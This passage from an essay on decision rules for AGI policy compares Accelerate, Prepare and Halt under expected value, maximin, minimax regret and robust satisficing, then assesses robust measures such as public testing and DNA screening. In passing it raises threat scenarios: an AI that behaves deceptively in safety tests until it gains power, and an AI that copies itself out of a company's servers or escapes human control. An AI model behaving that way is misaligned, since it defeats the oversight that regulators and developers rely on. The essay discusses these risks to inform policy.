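Accelerate gets the most out of AI when nothing goes wrong and ends in disaster when alignment is hard. Halt gives up most of the benefits in every outcome. It does slightly better when alignment is hard, because visible failures would persuade other countries to join in.

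The usual first step is to discard any dominated policy, meaning one for which another policy does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. No policy in the table dominates another. But if the officials had left hard alignment off their list of outcomes, Accelerate would dominate both alternatives and be the only policy left. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) warn more generally that an incomplete list of possibilities can make good options look dominated.

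The next step is to apply a decision rule. Here, w(a, s) is the score of policy a in outcome s, and p(s) is the probability of s.

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Choose the a with the largest Σ p(s) × w(a, s), summed over all s | Best average, weighted by probability |
| Maximin | Choose the a with the largest min w(a, s) over all s | Best worst case |
| Minimax regret | Choose the a with the smallest max r(a, s) over all s, where r(a, s) = (best score any policy gets in s) − w(a, s) | Smallest possible shortfall |
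| Robust satisficing | Accept a if w(a, s) ≥ t for every s, where t is a required score | Good enough in every outcome |

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. A year later, L. J. Savage objected in a review of the book that the rule was too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret instead.

A policy's regret in each outcome is the best score any policy gets in that outcome minus the policy's own score. The best scores are 70, 100 and 60, so Accelerate has regrets of 0, 0 and 60, Prepare has 5, 15 and 15, and Halt has 20, 50 and 0. The expected value calculation assumes a 10% chance of hard alignment and a 45% chance of each of the other two outcomes.

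| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 60 | 76.5 |
| Prepare | 45 | 15 | 72 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 51 |

Maximin picks Halt, minimax regret picks Prepare and expected value picks Accelerate, all from the same scores. Dominitz and Manski point out that all three rules are reasonable under decision theory, which does not rank them. A planner can still learn a lot from how each rule's choice responds to changes in the numbers or the options.

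### Expected value and its break-even points

Let p be the chance of hard alignment, and split the rest equally between the other two outcomes. The expected values are then:

- Accelerate: (70 + 100)(1 − p)/2 + 0p = 85 − 85p
- Prepare: (65 + 85)(1 − p)/2 + 45p = 75 − 30p
- Halt: (50 + 50)(1 − p)/2 + 60p = 50 + 10p

Prepare beats Accelerate when 75 − 30p > 85 − 85p, which means p must be above 2/11, or about 18%. Prepare beats Halt when 75 − 30p > 50 + 10p, which means p must be below 62.5%. Prepare is the best policy anywhere between about 18% and 62.5%, so the government only needs to know that p falls in that range.

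The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this sort of reasoning, known as breakeven analysis, for regulators who know only a range. His example, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), is a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth having even though nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. Suppose the government treated the AI Impacts survey's estimates of catastrophe as estimates of hard alignment, which they are not. Accelerate would score higher than Prepare at the median estimate of 10%, but the two would be practically level at the mean of 18%, with scores of 69.7 and 69.6.

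The break-even points also depend on the scores. If Prepare scored 30 instead of 45 when alignment is hard, it would be best only when p is between 25% and about 45%. They also depend on splitting the remaining probability equally, which no evidence supports. The equal split comes from the principle of insufficient reason, under which people who know nothing about the odds treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, since by assumption there is no reason to think the possibilities equally likely either. In this case, the planner can check how much the split matters. If all the remaining probability goes to slow progress, Prepare is best when p is between 10% and 50%. If it all goes to fast progress with easy alignment, the range is 25% to 70%. Prepare is therefore best under any split as long as p is between 25% and 50%.

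Writing about climate change, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but still advises governments to make their best guess and maximise expected value. The usual objection is that a policy that is best on one guess can be terrible on another that the evidence supports equally well. If the chance of hard alignment is 10%, Accelerate is ahead of Prepare by 4.5 points, but if it is 50%, Accelerate is behind by 17.5. A government with good reason to trust the 10% estimate should choose Accelerate, but one that picked 10% only because it needed a number would be risking a large loss for a small gain.

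### Maximin and precaution

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it uses only each option's worst score. Suppose Prepare scored 10,000 instead of 85 under easy alignment, because AGI cured nearly every disease. Maximin would still select Halt, because Prepare's worst score would still be 45.

Maximin is related to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. The strongest form of the principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein rejects that form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) as "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Continuing to build AI might end in disaster, and halting it might delay medicines or give a rival state the lead, so the strong principle forbids both. Maximin at least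 gives an answer, because it compares every option's worst case.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower kind of precaution with an example that Sunstein retells. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot. The other will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option is clearly wiser. Gardiner takes the conditions for such a choice from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice:

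- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options could lead to results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. In the three-policy example, the case for Halt meets these conditions only in part. Halt guarantees 50, and a possible score of 0 under Accelerate may well be unacceptable. But Prepare's worst score is 45, only five points below Halt's, and choosing Halt over Prepare gives up 15 points if progress is slow and 35 if alignment is easy. The argument therefore gives a reason to reject Accelerate but little reason to prefer Halt to Prepare, unless something as important as human survival depends on those five points.

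Critics say that the conditions make the rule trivial, since anybody would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein largely agrees. He notes that real precautions cost a lot, and that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Gardiner applied the argument to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied a similar one to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look dated.

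Economists have also objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. For example, one option might carry a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible result, while another carries a 60% chance of a very bad result and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would choose the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example works only because the odds are known, while the defence of maximin is for cases where nobody knows them.

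Milton Friedman would have denied that some events have no assignable probability. He thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, even though the dogs don't know the odds. Likewise, a legislator's vote on a waiting period may imply an estimate of the danger without the legislator knowing the odds.

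Sunstein concedes more to the objection that total ignorance of the odds is rare. Regulators can often at least put a risk between 1% and 5%, and then they can do better than maximin. But he thinks there are exceptions, such as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between estimates of 10% and 60%.

Sunstein's view of maximin has varied. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* calls it "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present". Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against the worst cases, partly because politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under certain conditions. The 2024 paper considers how much worse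 the worst case is than the alternatives' worst cases, and how much the government would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but Sunstein probably would not ban it, because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. He also warns that a society that tried to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knows to be likely.

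Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable in the hardest cases, where a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more is unwise, and he includes AI among the examples. This is a judgement that he does not claim to derive from any rule.

He mentions a compromise from experiments on how people would distribute income. Most participants wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a minimum. A government could likewise rule out any AI policy whose worst score is below some floor, then choose among the rest by expected value. With a floor of 40, it would exclude Accelerate and choose Prepare even when the chance of hard alignment is only 10%. With a floor of 50, it would choose Halt. The government would then have to defend the floor, which may be easier to discuss in public than a probability.

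### Minimax regret and the list of options

Minimax regret takes account of missed benefits as well as disasters. Halt does badly under this rule because it would forgo 50 points if alignment turned out to be easy. Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because the largest regret measures how far a policy can fall short of the best available choice. Ministers also have a reason to like it, because voters will judge them with hindsight.

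Its weakness is that the ranking of two policies can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth policy, Dismantle, which destroys the world's most advanced AI chips. It scores 0 if progress is slow, 0 if alignment is easy and 100 if alignment is hard. The best score under hard alignment rises from 60 to 100, and the regrets change:

| Policy | Slow progress | Easy alignment | Hard alignment | Largest regret |
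|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| Halt | 20 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Dismantle | 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rule now picks Halt instead of Prepare, even though Dismantle ties for last place and nothing about Halt or Prepare has changed. Maximin and expected value don't have this problem, because the score they give each policy doesn't depend on the other policies.

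The switch is defensible, because if Dismantle would do so well under hard alignment, then Prepare falls further short of what was possible. But in politics, people argue about which options belong on the list. Under minimax regret, a campaigner who wants Halt could get it by persuading officials to assess a far more extreme option, and an industry lobbyist could try the same in the other direction. A government that uses the rule should check whether its choice changes when it removes the options it would never adopt.

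### Robust satisficing and how much is enough

In the example, the result of robust satisficing depends almost entirely on the required score. Prepare and Halt both pass at 45, only Halt passes at 50, and no policy passes at 55. This strict form of the rule, which requires a policy to reach the score in every outcome, is closely related to maximin, because a policy meets the requirement exactly when its worst score does. If the planner keeps raising the requirement, the last policy to pass is the one maximin would choose.

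A looser form is more common. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) ask what result would be good enough and then look for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. A policy can therefore fail in some circumstances and still be chosen. However, the choice can depend on how outcomes are counted. With a required score of 60, Accelerate and Prepare each succeed in two of the three outcomes and Halt succeeds in one. If officials split the outcome in which alignment is hard into three, Halt succeeds in three of five and ranks first.

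In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the worry that the robustness methods RAND analysts developed for long-term policy implicitly rely on probabilities. Counting outcomes, or measuring a range of them, gives each outcome a weight, and these weights behave just like equal probabilities. A planner who turned to robustness because nobody knows the probabilities would then still be using some.

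The planner might count probability estimates instead of outcomes, and prefer a policy that does acceptably well on most of the estimates the evidence allows. This seems to run into the same trouble, because someone who treats every chance of hard alignment from 0 to 100% as equally credible is working with an average of 50%, and could have put that number into the expected-value formula. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the estimates need not be rival guesses at one true probability. If the evidence is too thin for any single number to be right, weighing the estimates is not the same as saying how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The reply also does not help a planner who counts outcomes, because exactly one of the outcomes will happen.

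They then ask why a planner should settle for a "good enough" policy instead of looking for the one that is best on the widest range of estimates. They answer by comparing the estimates to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this by letting people vote for every option they find acceptable.

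The AI example can go wrong in the same way. With the equal split, Prepare is best for about 44% of the possible values of p, Halt for 37.5% and Accelerate for 18%. If officials replace Prepare with two slightly different versions, each best in half of Prepare's range, the versions get about 22% each and Halt wins. Suppose instead that a policy is approved at every value of p where its expected value is at least 60. Prepare is approved for half of the values, Accelerate for 29%, and Halt only when hard alignment is certain. Two similar versions of Prepare would each be approved for about half, so neither would reduce the other's share. The winner still depends on the required score. If it is 50, Halt is approved for every value of p and wins.

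This protection works only if the required score is fixed in advance. RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" as having small regret, and Mogensen and Thorstad object that regret brings back the dependence on the list of options. If "small" means 20 points or less, Prepare passes in all three outcomes until somebody adds Dismantle, and then it fails. Their other argument for a fixed standard is that if an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, no policy would have any regret, but everyone would still call it a catastrophe. The analysts use regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that matters less than consistency. They admit they have shown only that approval voting is better than choosing by first preferences. Some other voting method that needs no required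 score could be better still.

The case for a fixed standard is strong for AGI because the losses that worry people most are bad by any comparison. Agreeing on what the standard should be is harder. "Humanity keeps control of its future" would get wide support, but a required growth rate or a limit on job losses would not.

### Robust decision making, step by step

So far the policies and scores have been fixed. Robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, uses computer models to explore many more futures and to improve the policies along the way. The aim, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is better decisions and not better predictions. An early study by David Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, used the method to ask whether governments should combine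 carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology:

1. Propose policies and build a model. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. In their model, many different households and firms choose how to use energy, and those choices affect the economy and everyone's later choices.
2. Set plausible ranges for the unknowns. Some quantities were well established, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. For others the evidence gave only a range. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range.
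3. Run every policy through the futures. The analysts reduced the problem to the five unknowns that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in each future.
4. Find the conditions in which a policy fails. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone when people differed in their preferences and when new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.
5. Revise and repeat. The analysts go back to the full range of values and look for futures that break the recommended policy. They use any they find to design a better policy, and run the analysis again.

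In this approach, analysts bring in probabilities late, if at all. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the standard assumptions. The combined policy was best when both probabilities were moderate or high. A politician could use the map without first agreeing on the probabilities, much as a reader can use the 18% and 62.5% in the AI example.

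Revising the options is probably the most useful step. In the AI example, Prepare scores only 45 under hard alignment. Suppose officials add a tested means of stopping all large training runs within days. This lowers the score by 5 points in each of the outcomes where it isn't needed and raises it by 10 under hard alignment, so the new policy scores 60, 80 and 55. It meets the requirement of 55, which no earlier option did, and now ranks above Halt under maximin. The original Prepare is still best under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 15 against 20 for the revised version, so these two rules now lead to versions of the same policy. Accelerate still has the highest expected value at a 10% chance of hard alignment.

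Decision-makers who use RDM still need a decision rule. Lempert and colleagues have written that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" and leaves decision-makers with a few key trade-offs to consider. There is also little evidence that it leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the policies take decades to have their full effects, and that existing tests of the method examine how people use and perceive it today.

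### Attempts to use the method for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full RDM analysis of AGI policy, though several people have recommended one. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) recommends that New Zealand use RDM in its approach to AI, alongside precaution and regular policy reviews, but does not model anything.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most developed proposal. It argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and largely neglect what companies, governments and others would do together if prevention failed. Plans that depend on one forecast tend to end either in gridlock, because people cannot agree on the forecast, or in overconfidence. But people who disagree about the odds of an event can still tell each other how they would respond to it.

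Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as an AI model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and they could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

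Like RDM, the registry would test plans against many futures, but people would do the testing instead of a simulation. It would also test responses to a crisis, and would not by itself show a legislature whether to accelerate, prepare or halt. Companies also have reasons to resist it. Mengesha acknowledges that vague plans preserve their bargaining power, and that each company would bear the cost of its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

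Crisis exercises come closer to testing a plan in practice. Girven describes a programme that ran 52 two-hour exercises with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each exercise used one of nine crises related to AGI, which included economic disruption, cyberattacks and rogue AI agents. Such exercises can reveal that a plan depends on an official who has no authority to act, which a computer model would probably miss. But the programme used only nine scenarios, compared with 1,611 in the carbon-tax study, and because people chose them, they are likely to omit possibilities those people did not think of.

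A full RDM study would face a harder problem than the climate study did. Robalino and Lempert could take their ranges from measurements and from decades of economic research. There is no comparable evidence on how likely a given safety test is to catch a misaligned system, or on how much a halt in one country would slow the others. Analysts could let those quantities vary widely, but then nearly every policy would fail in some futures, and the results would depend on which relationships were built into the model. For example, if the model omitted deceptive AI, even thousands of runs would not show how a policy performs against it. The method looks more promising for narrower questions, such as how long a waiting period should be or how many inspectors a regulator needs, where there are fewer unknowns and a wrong answer is easier to notice.

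### Making the decision in stages

Nordström is sceptical that formal decision rules suit AI policy at all. These rules assume that the decision-maker has a clear set of options and outcomes, but even the definition of AI is disputed. Nordström recommends that governments examine how they have described the problem and spread the decision over time. Nordström wrote this advice for public services, but much of it would apply to AGI.

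How people describe a problem affects which options they consider. A European Union expert group's recommendations used the phrase "AI solutions", which implies that there is a problem and that AI will solve it. Nordström worries that technology companies have helped to present AI as inevitable and necessary for growth, which leaves governments to ask only how to limit the harm. Regulators treated genetically modified crops much more cautiously, despite the possible benefits. In the three-policy example, officials who took AI's arrival as a given might never have listed Halt as an option, and a decision rule can only choose among the options listed.

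Nordström considers three strategies for timing a decision, drawing on work by the philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn. One is to postpone the decision, either by simply waiting or by using the time to gather information. The European Parliament suggested the second kind of delay in 2021, when it invited the European Commission to consider a moratorium on public authorities' use of facial recognition in public spaces until the technology met certain standards. Nordström advises against relying on postponement alone, since much of the uncertainty about AI will remain.

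A government can also decide provisionally and reconsider after a set time. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but if everyone expects a rule to change, agencies and companies may not bother to carry it out properly. Alternatively, the government can break the problem into linked decisions and plan each with the later ones in mind. Nordström favours this last approach as the most flexible. For example, a government might settle the rules for AI in its own agencies before it attempts a general AI law. To keep the policy stable, it should also say in advance what would justify reopening a decision.

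The strategies can change the choice between Accelerate, Prepare and Halt. Each score in the example is for a government that picks one policy and keeps it. If the government could start with Prepare and switch to Halt as soon as alignment looked hard, it might get most of Prepare's score in the good outcomes (65 or 85) and close to Halt's score of 60 in the bad one. Under most of the rules, this would be better than any of the original policies, provided the evidence arrived in time and the government could still act on it.

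## Choosing measures that help in every outcome

Decision rules can disagree about whole policies such as Accelerate, Prepare and Halt, but governments mostly adopt smaller measures one at a time, such as a budget for a testing agency. Some of these measures are what planners call robust, meaning that they do acceptably well in every outcome considered. People who disagree about the future of AI can still vote for them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

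### Three questions for any proposal

A planner can sort proposals by asking three questions about each one:

1. What would it do in each outcome, compared with not adopting it? "It reduces risk" is too vague an answer, because a measure can reduce one risk and increase another.
2. What would it cost if the danger it addresses never appears? The cost can include lost products, lost freedom and lost time as well as money.
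3. What has to be true for the first two answers to hold?

People easily skip the third question. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to prepare the US for AI that automates AI research. Each measure had to meet five criteria, one of which was a low cost or a clear benefit even if the danger proves unlikely. ("Low-regret" here means that little is lost if the worry was mistaken, which is looser than the minimax regret rule.) Most of the measures fit that description, but the list also includes tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China. Fist and colleagues think these controls, combined with other steps such as protecting American models from theft, could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead helps if the US uses the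 time to be careful. But if the main danger is a war brought on by the race, trying to leave China two years behind could make that danger worse, so the controls are low-regret only if China will tolerate them.

### Four measures compared

The table applies the first question to four common proposals. Its entries are judgements, and a planner's colleagues will probably dispute some of them.

| Measure | AI stays short of AGI | Someone uses AI in a mass attack | A few people control aligned AGI | AGI escapes human control |
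|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public capacity to test AI systems | Buyers and regulators learn what products can do | Helps if testers see the model before release | Gives the government its own experts | May give a warning, or false reassurance |
| Transparency rules for developers | Some benefit, at a modest cost | Some benefit | Outsiders can see power building up | Helps if developers notice the problem |
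| Screening of DNA orders | Also stops attackers who don't use AI | Blocks an important step | Little effect | Blocks one route to harm |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Less competition and research | Probably delays the attack | Makes the concentration worse | Leaves fewer developers to watch |

The US already has a public testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues argue that testers need access before release because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They also warn that models often reach top scores on leading tests within two years, so a testing body has to keep writing new tests.

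The case for testing models before release assumes that a model's behaviour in a test shows how it will behave elsewhere. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Testing such a system could do more harm than not testing it, if officials saw it pass and allowed a release they would otherwise have delayed. Testing helps in every outcome only if officials treat a pass as weak evidence of safety.

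Transparency rules depend on what developers know and are willing to report. The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a new model inside the company, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Rules about internal use matter because a company could use a model to speed up its own research long before the public saw it. Fist and colleagues think the leading companies in the US and China already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would give little away. Even so, Fist and colleagues would legally require companies to disclose only how they manage risk. Whistleblower protections help if a company is dishonest, but they can't bring out faults that nobody has noticed.

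Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders for signs that someone is trying to build a dangerous pathogen. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Screening blocks one of the practical steps, so it works whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model or a textbook. Policymakers can therefore adopt it without settling how much AI helps amateurs, which experts still dispute. According to Fist and colleagues, researchers had measured no significant effect as of mid-2025, but models have kept improving on every biology benchmark since.

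Screening works only against attackers who have to buy from a company that screens, and a government with its own laboratories does not have to. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that states will be able to engineer pathogens with AI even if safeguards prevent most individuals from doing so. Screening is still worth having in every outcome, but it does not address this part of the threat.

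Limits on releasing model weights do not help in every outcome. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot take them back. If AI might escape control, limits help by keeping the number of developers small enough for a government to watch them all. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits would also concentrate the market and leave many products dependent on the same few models. A single flaw could then expose all of those products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a study of AI scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that open weights encourage innovation and prevent concentration of power, but that society needs strong defences against their misuse.

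The usefulness of the limits also depends on whether withholding weights keeps a capability scarce. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. With a gap of that size, American limits would mostly delay the spread of a capability.

Officials can sometimes revise a measure that doesn't help in every outcome. Instead of banning the release of weights, they could ask for a short period in which testers examine a model and defenders use it to fix their software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild step that could give defenders more time. A short testing period would do much less harm than a ban if AI proves ordinary, but it would also protect less if AI proves dangerous, because the weights would still be released eventually.

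### Policies that depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. They call investments robust-across-scenarios if they are worth making whether AI transforms society in 2030, in 2050 or through methods nobody uses today. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, testing, the tracking of trends and forums for international coordination. These investments last because they build institutions that don't depend on a particular technology. Timeline-contingent strategies make sense only under one view of when advanced AI will arrive. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume it will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to AI's effects on jobs assumes it won't.

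Different kinds of policy also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, and would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until signs such as job losses and falling wages appear, but governments have to start improving unemployment insurance and retraining before then, because that work takes years. Research funding, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting them is expensive.

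The advice on research and infrastructure makes sense whenever AGI arrives, but not in every outcome. If alignment is hard, steady support for American AI development could bring a disaster sooner, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably oppose it on any timeline. Sarma and colleagues take US leadership in AI as a goal, so they don't test the advice against that possibility. A planner who uses their categories needs to check separately how each measure would fare in different outcomes.

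A popular argument for preparing early is that under-preparing does more harm than over-preparing. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and better-organised countries may pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has merely paid early for expertise and monitoring that it could use anyway.

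Critics of precautionary measures argue that their harms are hard to see. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies over startups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Politicians tend to give these diffuse losses too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe. The argument for precaution can also justify almost any measure, because someone can always point to a small chance of disaster.

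Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute by favouring actions that are useful across scenarios. The two cases also fit different measures. If Congress paid CAISI $84 million every year from 2027 to 2050, the total would be about $2 billion, and the country would have a useful testing body throughout. The cost of over-preparing in this way is small and fairly well known. A licensing system for AI models could cost far more, and nobody can say how much, so the claim that under-preparing is worse needs much stronger evidence for licensing.

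### The resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy programme on the likelihood that the experts will keep disagreeing. They don't expect compromise to work, because the two camps' defences conflict. Containing a superintelligence calls for central control of AI, while protecting people from others who use AI for terrorism, repression or profit calls for spreading power and access more widely.

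One part of the programme is to reduce uncertainty. Researchers know very little, for example, about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so its coverage depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also want officials to count better evidence as a benefit when they assess any AI policy. In a dispute over open and closed models, this benefit can favour either side, because open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, but closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

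The largest part is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, recover and adapt. They group the measures into four classes:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building capacity through risk research, expertise in government, transparency and international cooperation;
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to adopt AI;
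- promoting competition, including through open models, and having several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three classes as "no regret" policies. They admit that competition and open models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures, and want governments to be ready to change course. That readiness helps less with open models than with regulators, because a government can merge its regulators again but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

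Calling labour-market policy "no regret" is also an overstatement. Stronger protection for workers may be useful however AI develops, but voters disagree about it for reasons unrelated to AI, such as differing values.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The programme's third part is to avoid drastic steps that would backfire if AI proved ordinary. The writer Derek Thompson challenged this part in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He praised the "normal technology" essay and agreed that it fitted much of the evidence so far, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He cited an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary"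 regulation of what companies may sell.

In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slow workplace adoption they expect does not protect against misuse, because attackers need not wait for organisations to change their habits. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. For years, programs have been better at finding software flaws than any unaided person, and anyone can download them. These programs have mainly strengthened defence, because defenders fund them and have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that, for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

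They then give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred or that someone has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

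An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Restrictions on nuclear weapons are their example of ones that worked to some extent, though they required inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

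The marks alone are not enough to separate good measures from bad ones. DNA screening has the first two, because it guards against expected attacks and inconveniences companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong, yet Kapoor and Narayanan support it. How heavy the burden is and whether a gentler alternative would work seem to matter more. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the marks as a matter of degree, and they count it against an intervention if alternatives exist.

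They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium. Fist and colleagues think advanced chips come close to being one. American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and China still depends on foreign machines to make chips. But that tenfold advantage has produced a lead of only about eight months. On present evidence, chip controls can slow a rival but not keep a dangerous ability rare for long.

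The most damaging point against the resilience programme is the US government's record on resilience, which even Kapoor and Narayanan, who advocate the programme, call "underwhelming". Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies, which American government is bad at securing. A restriction may need only an order from the president to a few companies. Even where the camps agree, as on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action. They warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will end up taking drastic steps that are more onerous and less effective.

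Their programme therefore depends on an assumption about government as well as one about AI. A fair comparison is between the resilience that governments would actually deliver and the restrictions they would actually enforce, both of which fall short of how they are described in essays.

### Whether resilience can come in time

Even a competent government might be too slow. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in widely used software with AI. If it started when the best American model gained a new hacking ability, and open models followed eight months later, it would finish 28 months after attackers everywhere got that ability. Early repairs would help well before then, but the schools, hospitals and small agencies with the weakest defences might wait longest. In the summer of 2026, Fist and colleagues thought the US had about four months before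 Chinese organisations could widely use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Biological attacks are even harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Attackers mainly lack knowledge and practical skill, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders need factories, equipment and stockpiles. Fist and colleagues conclude that AI will speed up attackers more than defenders, so the encouraging history of software security may be a poor guide to pandemics.

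Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if AGI arrived by 2029, as some company leaders expect. They see this as a reason to start immediately with whatever governments can do fastest. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers and other participants in an exercise simulating a robot insurgency also stressed building resilience before such a crisis. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan already in place.

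A deeper objection is that resilience addresses the wrong danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind AI 2027, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and rejects the idea that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. It also argues that the pace of change depends on the most aggressive adopters, so cautious hospitals will not slow it much if AI companies, politicians and armies use each new system immediately. If that is right, secure hospitals and good DNA screening would still save lives in many outcomes, but they would do little to stop an AI that people could no longer control. A government worried about that outcome also needs another measure, such as a pause.

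### What opposed forecasters both support

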